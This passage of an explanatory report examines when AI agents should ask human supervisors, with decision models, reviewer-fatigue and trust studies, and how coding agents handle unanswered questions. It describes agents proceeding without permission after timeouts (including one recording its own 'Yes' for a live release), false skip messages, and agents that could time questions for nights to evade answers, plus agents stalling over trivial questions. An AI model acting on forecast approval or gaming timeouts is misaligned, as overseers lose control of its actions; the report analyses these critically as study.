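The expected saving falls below the search cost of 0.1 after five failures, which is why the limit is five searches. If the manager were available in only one period in ten, a success would save 11 points, and the agent should stop after seven failures.

With these numbers, the agent should ask at once if the interruption cost κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60.

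### When agents should ask more

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can make it right for an agent to ask the manager sooner, even though it isn't idle. In their example, w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1 and a is 0.5. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and a single search settles whether they do.

| Agent's remaining work | Loss if it searches first | Loss if it asks first | Chance that the manager has to answer, under the better plan |
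|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 | 50% |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 | 75% |

An agent that searches first postpones its work by one period. If the search succeeds, it still has that work to do, which adds half a point on average. An agent that asks first can work while the manager answers, and it searches only if she is unavailable. The extra work therefore delays it only when she is unavailable and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time and adds a quarter of a point on average.

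The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. Suppose the same agent, with one period of work left, can't search once it has asked. It should search first, because that loses 3.60 points and asking at once loses 4. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question, it should ask at once and lose 3.55. Compared with searching first, faster completion reduces the loss by 0.75 points and fewer searches reduce it by 0.05, while extra interruptions add 0.50 and extra answers add 0.25. The total loss falls, although the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

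A gain of 0.05 points is small, and it depends on the penalty for an interruption. If κ were above 1.1 instead of 1, the agent with work left should search first. But the pattern extends beyond this example. When agents could search repeatedly, Wang and colleagues found that one more period of work raised the optimal number of human answers in at least 88% of the single-task settings they tried. Withdrawal lowered the total loss in every such setting, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. Judging agents by how rarely they ask would therefore penalise some of the best policies.

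### Why no priority list is always right

The simplest way to divide the manager's time is to score each question, for example by urgency, and have her answer the highest-scoring one first. Wang and colleagues prove with a small example that no score computed from each task alone is always optimal.

In the example, the manager is available in every period and the agents have no other work. Task A loses 4 points per period, and one search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B loses 1 point per period, and one search has a 10% chance of settling it. Task C loses half a point per period, and only the manager can settle it. A search deducts 0.01 points, and asking and answering together deduct 0.10.

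Suppose only A and B are waiting, and the manager answers A while B's agent searches. The losses in the first period are 5 points for delay, 0.10 for the answer and 0.01 for the search. The search has a 90% chance of failing, in which case B loses another 1.10 points, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If she instead answers B while A's agent searches, the search has a 25% chance of failing, in which case A loses another 4.10 points, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10, or about 6.14.

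Adding C raises the first period's loss to 5.61 points. If she answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B and C both still need her, for a loss of 2.20 points, and a 10% chance that only C does, for a loss of 0.60. If she answers B first, there is a 75% chance that only C still needs her and a 25% chance that A and C both do, for a loss of 5.20.

| Tasks waiting | Expected loss if she answers A first | Expected loss if she answers B first |
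|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

When C is also waiting, it matters more that the manager is free in the next period, and A's search is much more likely to free her than B's. If A and B are each scored without considering the other tasks, their scores stay the same when C arrives, so their ranking is wrong either with C or without it.

Reversals like this are rare. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks and kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks clearly deserved the earlier answer. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of them and changed the best decision in 0.8%. An imperfect score may therefore still work well, even though the proof rules out a score that is always right.

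The model leaves out that tasks can also obstruct each other directly. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others during the San Francisco outage. Remote staff may have needed to free particular cars first to clear the jam, which is hard if they handle each car as a separate case.

### Putting a price on the manager's attention

The controller could find the best plan exactly by solving the whole problem as an MDP, but the number of states and plans grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only small problems exactly. For each task i, it calculates the expected loss V_i if the task had the manager to itself. For each pair, it calculates the loss V_ij if the two tasks shared her. The price of sharing is the difference:

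Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j.

The estimated loss for the whole set is the sum of all the V_i and Δ_ij. In every period, the controller picks the available plan with the lowest immediate loss plus estimated future loss, observes what happens, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose two agents can only wait for the manager, who is available half the time. Their tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1. She should answer the more urgent question first, so the other task waits two extra periods on average, and the loss from sharing her is 2 points. Now add a third task with a weight of 0.5. The loss from sharing her with each of the other tasks is 1 point, so the pairwise losses add up to 4. This equals the actual total loss, because the second task waits two extra periods on average and the third waits four, losing 2 points each.

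Comparing tasks two at a time can miss a bottleneck that only appears with three. If the manager is always available and three agents each have two periods of work left, she can answer any two of them before they need the answer. The loss calculated for each pair is therefore zero, but with all three, one agent has to wait. Because answering now and answering later look equally good in this case, Wang and colleagues break ties in favor of answering now. They prove that if no search can succeed any more, the policy's loss is at most twice the minimum.

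They tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough to compute the optimum as well.

| Policy | Average loss above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Plan each task as if it had the manager to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
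| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% are relative to crude rules, two of which never search. A planner that weighs searching against asking for each task, but ignores the other tasks, already achieves most of those savings. Putting a value on the manager's attention helps more as more agents share it. In larger simulations, the saving over that planner rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

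Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out the tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery limit it didn't know. It could ask a scripted human or search packets of documents, most of which were drafts, outdated versions or papers about other purchases. The agents chose the right supplier in all 640 tasks. The pairwise policy had the lowest average loss in all four settings, tying with two other policies in one.

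Its advantage over the planner that ignores other tasks was largest, at 11.2%, when the human was available a quarter of the time and each search deducted 1.5 points. A search had a 24% chance of success, and an answer from the human deducted half a point. For one agent with no other work, a search saves an expected 0.24 × (0.5 + 1/0.25) = 1.08 points, which is less than the 1.5 deducted, so the agent shouldn't search. If a second agent is waiting behind it, a successful search also shortens that agent's wait by four periods, which raises the expected saving to 2.04 points and makes the search worthwhile. The 11.2% is imprecise because there were only ten sets of tasks per setting (the standard deviation across sets was 27.2%), but the model predicts an advantage of 9.4%.

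### If the manager's availability is wrong or changes

The model treats the manager's availability, a, as known in advance and unaffected by how many questions she has already received. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy a value that was 0.2 too low, its loss relative to the optimum averaged only 0.74% but reached 10.3% in the worst case. The planner that ignores other tasks did better, at 0.53% and 5.8%. If the controller underestimates the manager's availability, its agents waste effort on searches that a quick answer would have made unnecessary. A value 0.2 too high did much less harm, with an average loss of 0.17%.

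Real people are also available in stretches, often answering several questions in one sitting, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A manager who has just answered one question is therefore more likely than usual to answer the next, so agents should have their questions ready when a sitting starts.

Their assumption that every answer is correct is harder to defend when one person answers many questions. In the model, an additional question can delay the manager's answers but never makes them less accurate.

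### Slower and less careful answers

The closest evidence comes from people who review code written by agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a change proposed for review before it enters the project.

| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
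| Share approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Share with changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time until the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The first three rows order the reviews by the reviewer's experience and compare the first tenth with the last. The last row compares the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record, and there approvals rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. An agent that had learned to expect half of its reviews within four hours would later have received fewer than half in that time.

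Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Those whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, so better code from the agents would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues have no measure of code quality and say they can't establish the cause. The longer delays may likewise come from a growing backlog or from changes in when agents submitted their work.

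Other work on coding agents is consistent with this but gives no error rates. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Since these are reports of trouble, they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

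Users who approve fewer actions by hand may still be supervising the agent closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have stopped checking every step so they could watch for the steps that matter.

Careless approval is hard for an agent to detect because the replies keep coming. Suppose 10% of the actions agents propose are harmful. A careful manager approves 95% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones, so 1.2% of the actions she approves are harmful. If she gets so many requests that she reads only half and approves the rest, the figure rises to 5.9%. Her replies may also arrive faster, and an agent that tracked only response times would rate her as a better person to ask.

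A controller could allow for this by raising the interruption cost with each recent question. That would change some of the results above. In the example with one period of work left, raising the cost from 1 to just over 1.1 was enough to make searching first the better plan.

The order and wording of messages matter too. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as a fixed supply, so one alert delays awareness of the next. In its example, an operator supervises firefighting drones. One drone meets dangerously high wind, and soon afterwards another's battery is about to fail. A detailed wind warning is clear but delays the battery warning. If the operator already expects strong wind, a brief warning is enough, and she hears about the battery sooner. The paper's system estimates what the operator currently believes and plans several messages ahead. In a computational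 comparison with simpler methods, it was effective only when it did both.

### How requests affect trust

Asking for help may also change how much a supervisor trusts the agent. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava studied this in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), using a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves. The robot could try to pick up an object itself or ask the supervisor to do it by remote control, and the supervisor could also step in without being asked. They used the behaviour of 33 students to estimate a model in which trust is a hidden state, either high or low.

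| Event | Estimated effect on trust | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks for help with an easy object | No change | 11 if trust was high, 34 if it was low |
| Robot asks for help with a hard object | 13% chance that low trust becomes high | 17 |
| Robot picks up a hard object by itself | 64% chance that low trust becomes high | 27 |
| Robot fails with a hard object | 33% chance that high trust becomes low | 7 |
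| Robot fails with an easy object | 71% chance that high trust becomes low | 19 |

The 13% is smaller than its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for help repairs trust. The evidence that failures damage trust is much stronger, and a robot that asks at least avoids the risk of failing.

Mangalindan and colleagues then computed the best policy, in which the robot never asks for help with easy objects and asks for help with hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. Any repair of trust hardly affects this threshold. A successful pick-up earns 3 points, a failure loses 4, a request for help earns 1 and an uninvited intervention earns nothing. The robot succeeds with 75% of the hard objects it attempts, and supervisors let it try 94% of the time when trust is high and 43% when it is low. An attempt is worth 1.18 points on average with high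 trust and 0.54 with low trust, so it is worth more than the 1 point for asking only when the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. The robot should ask a distrustful supervisor for help mainly because she would probably interrupt its attempt anyway.

In a second experiment with 18 people, this policy reached a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. Average trust on a questionnaire was 50.7 after working with the robot that used the policy and 44.9 after working with the one that never asked. The comparison supports asking sometimes over never asking, but it doesn't separate the effect of the requests from the effect of fewer failures.

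Each supervisor in these experiments had one robot and nothing else to do, and the model assumes that the supervisor always helps when asked. A manager with ten agents may react differently after several requests. More trust isn't always better, because a supervisor who trusts an agent too much may stop checking its work.

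## What software agents do when a question times out

Coding agents built on language models often ask questions of users who have left the screen. The model writes a question, usually with a few suggested answers. The program it runs in shows the question to the user and later returns some text to the model. That text is all the model learns about the user's answer, so whoever writes the program decides what the model is told when the user doesn't reply.

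Developers have tried five fallbacks:

| Fallback | What the agent receives when time runs out | What a late answer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Nothing | Everything a prompt answer could have done |
| Stop the task | A refusal or an error | Restart the task, if the program saved its state |
| Continue on a default | A chosen option, or a notice that the user skipped the question | Change later steps only |
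| Take a provisional step | Nothing, and the question stays open | Confirm or reverse the step |
| Ask someone else | The other party's decision | Overrule it, if the agent can undo the action |

### Waiting without a limit

Anthropic tells developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code, that a question or permission request can stay pending indefinitely. If the user may take longer to reply than the developer's program can keep running, the program can save the session, exit and resume later. The agent never acts on a guess, and it can use an answer that comes three days later just as it would an immediate one.

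The usual complaint about this fallback is that agents stall for hours over trivial questions. In *Human-Near-the-Loop*, Barr describes running more than ten Claude Code sessions at once, along with more than 30 of OpenCode, another coding agent. He often comes back expecting a finished project and finds that an agent has stopped to ask him a silly question. His example is an agent that hangs for 25 minutes over which library to use for reading a program's arguments.

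Thariq, the Anthropic developer who maintains Claude Code's question tool, wrote on Hacker News that many users had complained about questions blocking long jobs. One user in that discussion had left Claude Code to work for hours and returned to a question it had asked near the start. Another described starting it before bed and finding that it had stopped after five minutes. These anecdotes don't show how often agents stall, but they explain why developers keep adding timeouts.

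Waiting also fails if the question disappears. In *Error waiting for user input*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that the tool's permission window sometimes vanished while the agent kept waiting for an answer.

### Stopping the task

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who run agents on the company's cloud platform, gives the example of an expense claim that waits up to seven days for approval. If nobody has decided by then, the program receives an empty result, reports an error and ends the task. On the eighth day there is no task left to approve, so the employee would presumably have to submit the claim again.

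This fallback depends on a few lines of code that check for an empty result. The guide's simplest example sets the same seven-day limit but leaves out that check, so if the result were empty, it would process the expense as though someone had approved it.

A September 2026 sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, asks its user to approve a simulated share purchase. It waits five seconds and makes up to five attempts. If it still has no valid answer, it denies the purchase and tells the agent that the denial was automatic. It also denies any later request that arises from the same instruction, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a yes. These limits are specific to the sample, and developers can set their own.

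The sample's limits were short because its programmer wanted to show them live. If users take five minutes to reply on average and the reply rate is constant, only 8% will answer within the 25 seconds. The rest can't approve anything else the agent requests for that instruction, even if they return moments later. This rule makes sense after a real refusal but is harsh on someone who was only away briefly.

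According to older Anthropic documentation, reposted as *ai workflow claude code user input*, a developer's program had 60 seconds to return the user's decision. After that, Claude treated the request as refused and tried a different approach. An agent that treats a timeout as a refusal may try to work around a step that the user would have approved.

### Continuing on a default

In mid-2026, Claude Code began answering its own questions if the user didn't reply within 60 seconds. *make claude code wait for your answer again*, a blog post by a user, objects that this is too little time. While one user in the Hacker News discussion was looking up the answer on a second screen, Claude Code continued without it.

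Thariq apologised there for the change. He said it had been well received inside Anthropic, but users should have had to switch it on, and the list of changes should have mentioned it. By early July, Anthropic had made waiting the default again. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, explains that users can still set a timeout, such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, after which Claude Code takes whichever option is then selected in the dialog. The user may not have chosen that option, so Tsukuboshi recommends keeping the timer off for important decisions.

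Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has had a similar timer. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, traces it to an optional field, autoResolutionMs, that the model can attach to a question. If the field is present, the program showing the question may resolve it without a reply after the stated time. Mercer gives this time as 60 seconds for questions in Codex's planning mode. (Mercer is a pen name at Aident, which sells tools for coding agents.) On 31 July 2026, a request for a setting to turn off the timer was still open on OpenAI's issue tracker.

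It is unclear whether the 60-second answer still applies in every version. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation classed the question tool as experimental in April 2026, and test builds from September still show a countdown on new questions. Users can check their own version with Mercer's test by having Codex ask a harmless question and leaving it unanswered for 75 seconds. Mercer also suggests telling Codex never to set the field. Some users report that Codex sets it anyway, so he provides a short script that removes the field before the question appears.

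With any such timer, a late answer can only affect what the agent does next. The five-minute timeout in the Electric Elves had this weakness in 2000.

### A skip that the user never sent

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also kept working when its questions went unanswered, apparently against its developers' intentions. In early 2026, a user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that the agent had asked questions about a plan, received no answer, started building and tried to push changes to a database. A Cursor employee called this a known issue and advised the user to answer before the timeout.

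In the spring, another user investigated what the agent had received. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes eight tests in which the user submitted no answer. Every time, the agent eventually received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The delay ranged from 18 minutes to more than three hours, and two tests with the same kind of question had delays of 18 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes. In an earlier session, the delay had been 44 seconds.

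A Cursor employee in that thread confirmed the fault. If the connection between the editor and the server closed after a period of inactivity, the pending question returned an empty result, which the program turned into the skip message. Nobody had chosen these timeouts, and they did not depend on the user or the importance of the question.

The message was misleading because it was identical to the one the agent received when a user pressed "Skip". An agent that learned from its log would have counted eight refusals in the tests, although the user had refused nothing. The reporter worked around this by telling the agent to note the time, ignore the skip, ask again in an ordinary message and end its turn.

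Late answers also got lost. The questions stayed on the screen after the agent had moved on, and in one case the false skip arrived while the user was still typing. When another user in the thread answered one of these leftover questions, the editor then showed the agent as running indefinitely.

In June, Cursor staff told the user who posted *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent builds no longer skipped questions automatically. The user tested version 3.7.40 by leaving the question untouched, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it. The agent received the skip message in all three cases.

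Staff later wrote in the thread *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting and a question stays open if the connection drops. They removed the false skip instead of adding a separate message for timeouts. This solves the problem as long as it covers every case, because any false skip that still got through would look like the user's choice.

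### Taking a step that the agent can undo

The September test builds of Codex let the agent keep working while its question stays open. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), an independent description based on OpenAI's code changes, gives the example of an agent that asks whether a renamed part of a program should still work under its old name. The agent receives nothing until the user answers, and no reply if the user skips the question. The countdown on a new question disappears once the user opens the question or starts typing. Half-written answers are kept if the connection drops, and the user can't submit one until it returns. Together, these should prevent the silent losses that Cursor's users reported.

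The agent can also make a provisional choice, as the report agent did when it built its charts before the manager had answered. For unattended runs, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* suggests that the agent take the most conservative interpretation and mark the place with a code comment. The user can then find and reverse the decision days later.

Before an agent continues without an answer, it needs a way to undo its changes. A user in the Hacker News discussion warned that Claude Code doesn't save a version of the files when it stops to ask. If it continues without an answer, it may overwrite work that exists nowhere else. Another user had once rebuilt lost files from the conversation log. A third pointed out that an agent managing a remote server may be unable to undo its changes.

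### Asking someone else

In Cloudflare's guide, the program sends a reminder if an approval request goes unanswered for four hours, and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours. Before each step it checks that the task is still waiting, so it doesn't contact the manager if the original approver has already answered. Passing the request on helps only if the manager is more likely to answer and has the authority to decide.

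Coding agents increasingly send permission requests to another model before the user sees them. OpenAI gives illustrative figures for its own staff's use of such a reviewer. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a user because they went outside the agent's restricted workspace. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

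The reviewer cut the number of interruptions from 720 to three, which left far fewer questions to time out. But we can't tell from these figures whether it approved the right requests, because a 99% approval rate could mean that nearly all of them were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a similar arrangement for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. A user who would have refused one of these actions may learn of it only after the agent has taken it.

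### When the agent lacks a preference

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion argued that Claude Code's question tool handles requests for authorisation, missing information and preferences, and that these requests shouldn't share a timeout rule. An agent that lacks a password or an account number has no sensible default, so it must keep looking or wait. If it lacks only a preference, such as which library to use, it can weigh the expected gain from proceeding against the expected loss.

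Suppose proceeding saves 1 hour if the user would have agreed with the agent's choice and costs 40 hours if she wouldn't. Let p be the chance that she disagrees. The agent gains by proceeding if

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 40,

so it should proceed only if p is below 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. An agent that is 90% sure of her preference might seem safe to leave alone, but on these numbers it would lose 3.1 hours on average by proceeding. In general, if proceeding saves s hours when she agrees and costs c hours when she doesn't, the limit is s / (s + c).

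| Case | Hours saved if she agrees | Hours lost if she disagrees | Proceed if the chance of disagreement is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will be back in an hour | 1 | 40 | 1 in 41 |
| She will be away overnight | 8 | 40 | 1 in 6 |
| She will be back in an hour, and the agent can undo the choice | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |

With a 60-second timer, the agent waits equally long whether the user has gone to look something up or gone to bed, and whether the question is about choosing a library or redesigning the database. The table also shows why making a choice reversible can help more than improving the forecast. Cutting the loss from 40 hours to 2 raises the acceptable chance of disagreement from 2.4% to 33%.

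A limit of 1 in 41 is also hard to verify. A user who disagreed with 1 in 41 of the agent's choices would still agree with 50 in a row 29% of the time. The chance of unbroken agreement falls below 5% only after 122 similar decisions, and few agents will have that much relevant history with one user.

### When the agent lacks permission

Barr's own remedy for stalled agents shows where this calculation no longer applies. He built a tool that lets his agents ask him a question with a deadline and use their best judgement if he doesn't answer. That works for choosing a library. But in his example, the agent asks whether it may release a program to the live system, waits one minute, and then records the answer "Yes" itself, with a note that the tests had passed. The log shows that the answer came from a timeout, which makes it less misleading than Cursor's skip message, but Barr still hasn't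 approved the release.

The argument against this design is that predicting approval does not give the agent permission to act. Even if the agent is 99% sure that the manager would approve the release, she has not approved it. She requires approval so that she can catch the agent's mistakes, including its mistakes about her. If a confident forecast could replace her approval, the requirement would stop the agent only when it already expected a refusal, and its overconfident mistakes would go through unchecked. The same objection applies to the 98% in the earlier example of the unanswered notice.

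The best reply is that she can give permission in advance. If she writes "release it if the tests pass and I haven't answered within an hour", the agent's authority to act after an hour of silence comes from her instruction, and the silence is only a condition she has set. Barr could say that he gave his agents such an instruction when he told them to use their best judgement.

That reply works only for actions the instruction covers. "Use your best judgement" clearly covers libraries, but it is doubtful whether it covers the live system that other people rely on. Mercer suggests a more precise instruction, under which an agent whose user is away may choose the narrowest option for research that only reads files. It must stop and wait before writing files, sending messages outside, making purchases, deleting things or changing permissions.

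The instruction must also come from the person with the authority to give it. Tsukuboshi notes that Claude Code reads the timeout only from a user's personal settings and ignores it in a project's shared settings, so one member of a team can't switch it on for everyone. By the same standard, the original 60-second timer lacked that authority, because many users didn't know it existed. A default the company has announced is better, but weaker evidence of a user's wishes than a setting she chose herself.

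When an approval arrives, the program still has to check who sent it. Claude Code used to treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as though the user had typed them. Anthropic has since changed this, so these messages can no longer approve a pending action.

Preferences and permissions are easy to mix up. An agent that asks "Should I delete the old tables or keep them?" may seem to be asking about a preference, but it needs permission to delete them. Claude Code's 60-second timer applied to its questions and not to its separate permission prompts. Thariq had not really intended the questions as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one.

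A program that checks for permission when the agent acts doesn't need to sort questions by their wording. One of Cloudflare's designs pauses the agent's code just before it uses a restricted tool and records the exact action it was about to take. If the user approves, the program reruns the code, using logged results for the steps already completed, and carries out the approved action. If an earlier question times out, the agent can then settle a matter of preference without also gaining permission to use a restricted tool.

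### Who chooses the moment to ask

If an agent may proceed when nobody replies, it can gain freedom by asking when a reply is unlikely. Suppose the manager answers 85% of questions within ten minutes during the day and 1% at night, and the agent may decide for itself after ten minutes without an answer. It would decide 15% of its questions alone if it asked during the day and 99% if it saved them for the night, while following the timeout rule exactly in both cases.

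If an agent's training rewards finished tasks and counts asking a question as sufficient consultation, the agent may learn that questions asked at night lead to fewer delays. It could learn this without intending to deceive anyone. None of the user reports above shows an agent timing its questions this way. But in Codex, as Mercer describes it, the model can decide whether a question gets a timer, which would give it a second way to avoid an answer.

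A timeout is safer when the surrounding program sets it, as in the Microsoft sample, and counts only the hours when the user is normally available. The program could also compare how often questions time out at different hours. A high rate at night is expected, but an agent that asks most of its important questions then is worth investigating.

### What the benchmarks test

An agent that learned a user's preferences earlier would have less to ask when she is away. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) test this in *Ask Now, Use Later* with ATRBench, a benchmark of 20 simulated users who have a total of 284 hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. In the first phase, the agent carries out everyday tasks for a user and can ask about preferences that the current task doesn't require. In the second phase, the user is offline, and the agent has to make decisions such as whether to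 accept an invitation to a crowded event.

Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, did badly without help. Giving them the relevant preference raised their success rate in the second phase by 62 to 77 percentage points. Prompting them to ask about preferences closed at most 15.5% of that gap. Their main problem was failing to obtain the right preferences.

The size of the gap is partly due to Wu and colleagues keeping only tests that a trial agent usually passed with the preference and usually failed without it. The results therefore show that agents rarely ask ahead, but not how often an unknown preference would cause trouble in ordinary use. For about 28% of the preferences, no first-phase task clearly involved the same kind of action, so the agent had little to prompt the right question.

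The simulated user in ATRBench always replies while she is online. She gives a prepared answer if the agent's question matches one of her preferences and a stock reply if it asks about a preference she doesn't have. When she is offline, the agent can't ask her anything. The agent therefore never has to decide how long to wait for a reply or how to interpret a missing one.

Other work tests whether an agent can take in new information while it is still reasoning. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) run several processes of the same model at once and let each read the others' working memory. One process can keep reasoning while another writes to the user or watches for events. They tried this on live video, video games and system monitoring, using existing models without special training.

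An agent with this ability could use a late answer as soon as it arrived. But the three tasks test reactions to input that arrives, so an agent could do well on all of them and still handle silence badly.

Simulated people leave questions unanswered in the HARPS drone searches and in Wang and colleagues' purchasing tasks. But neither test included an answer that arrived after the agent had acted on its own guess, which happened repeatedly to Cursor's users.
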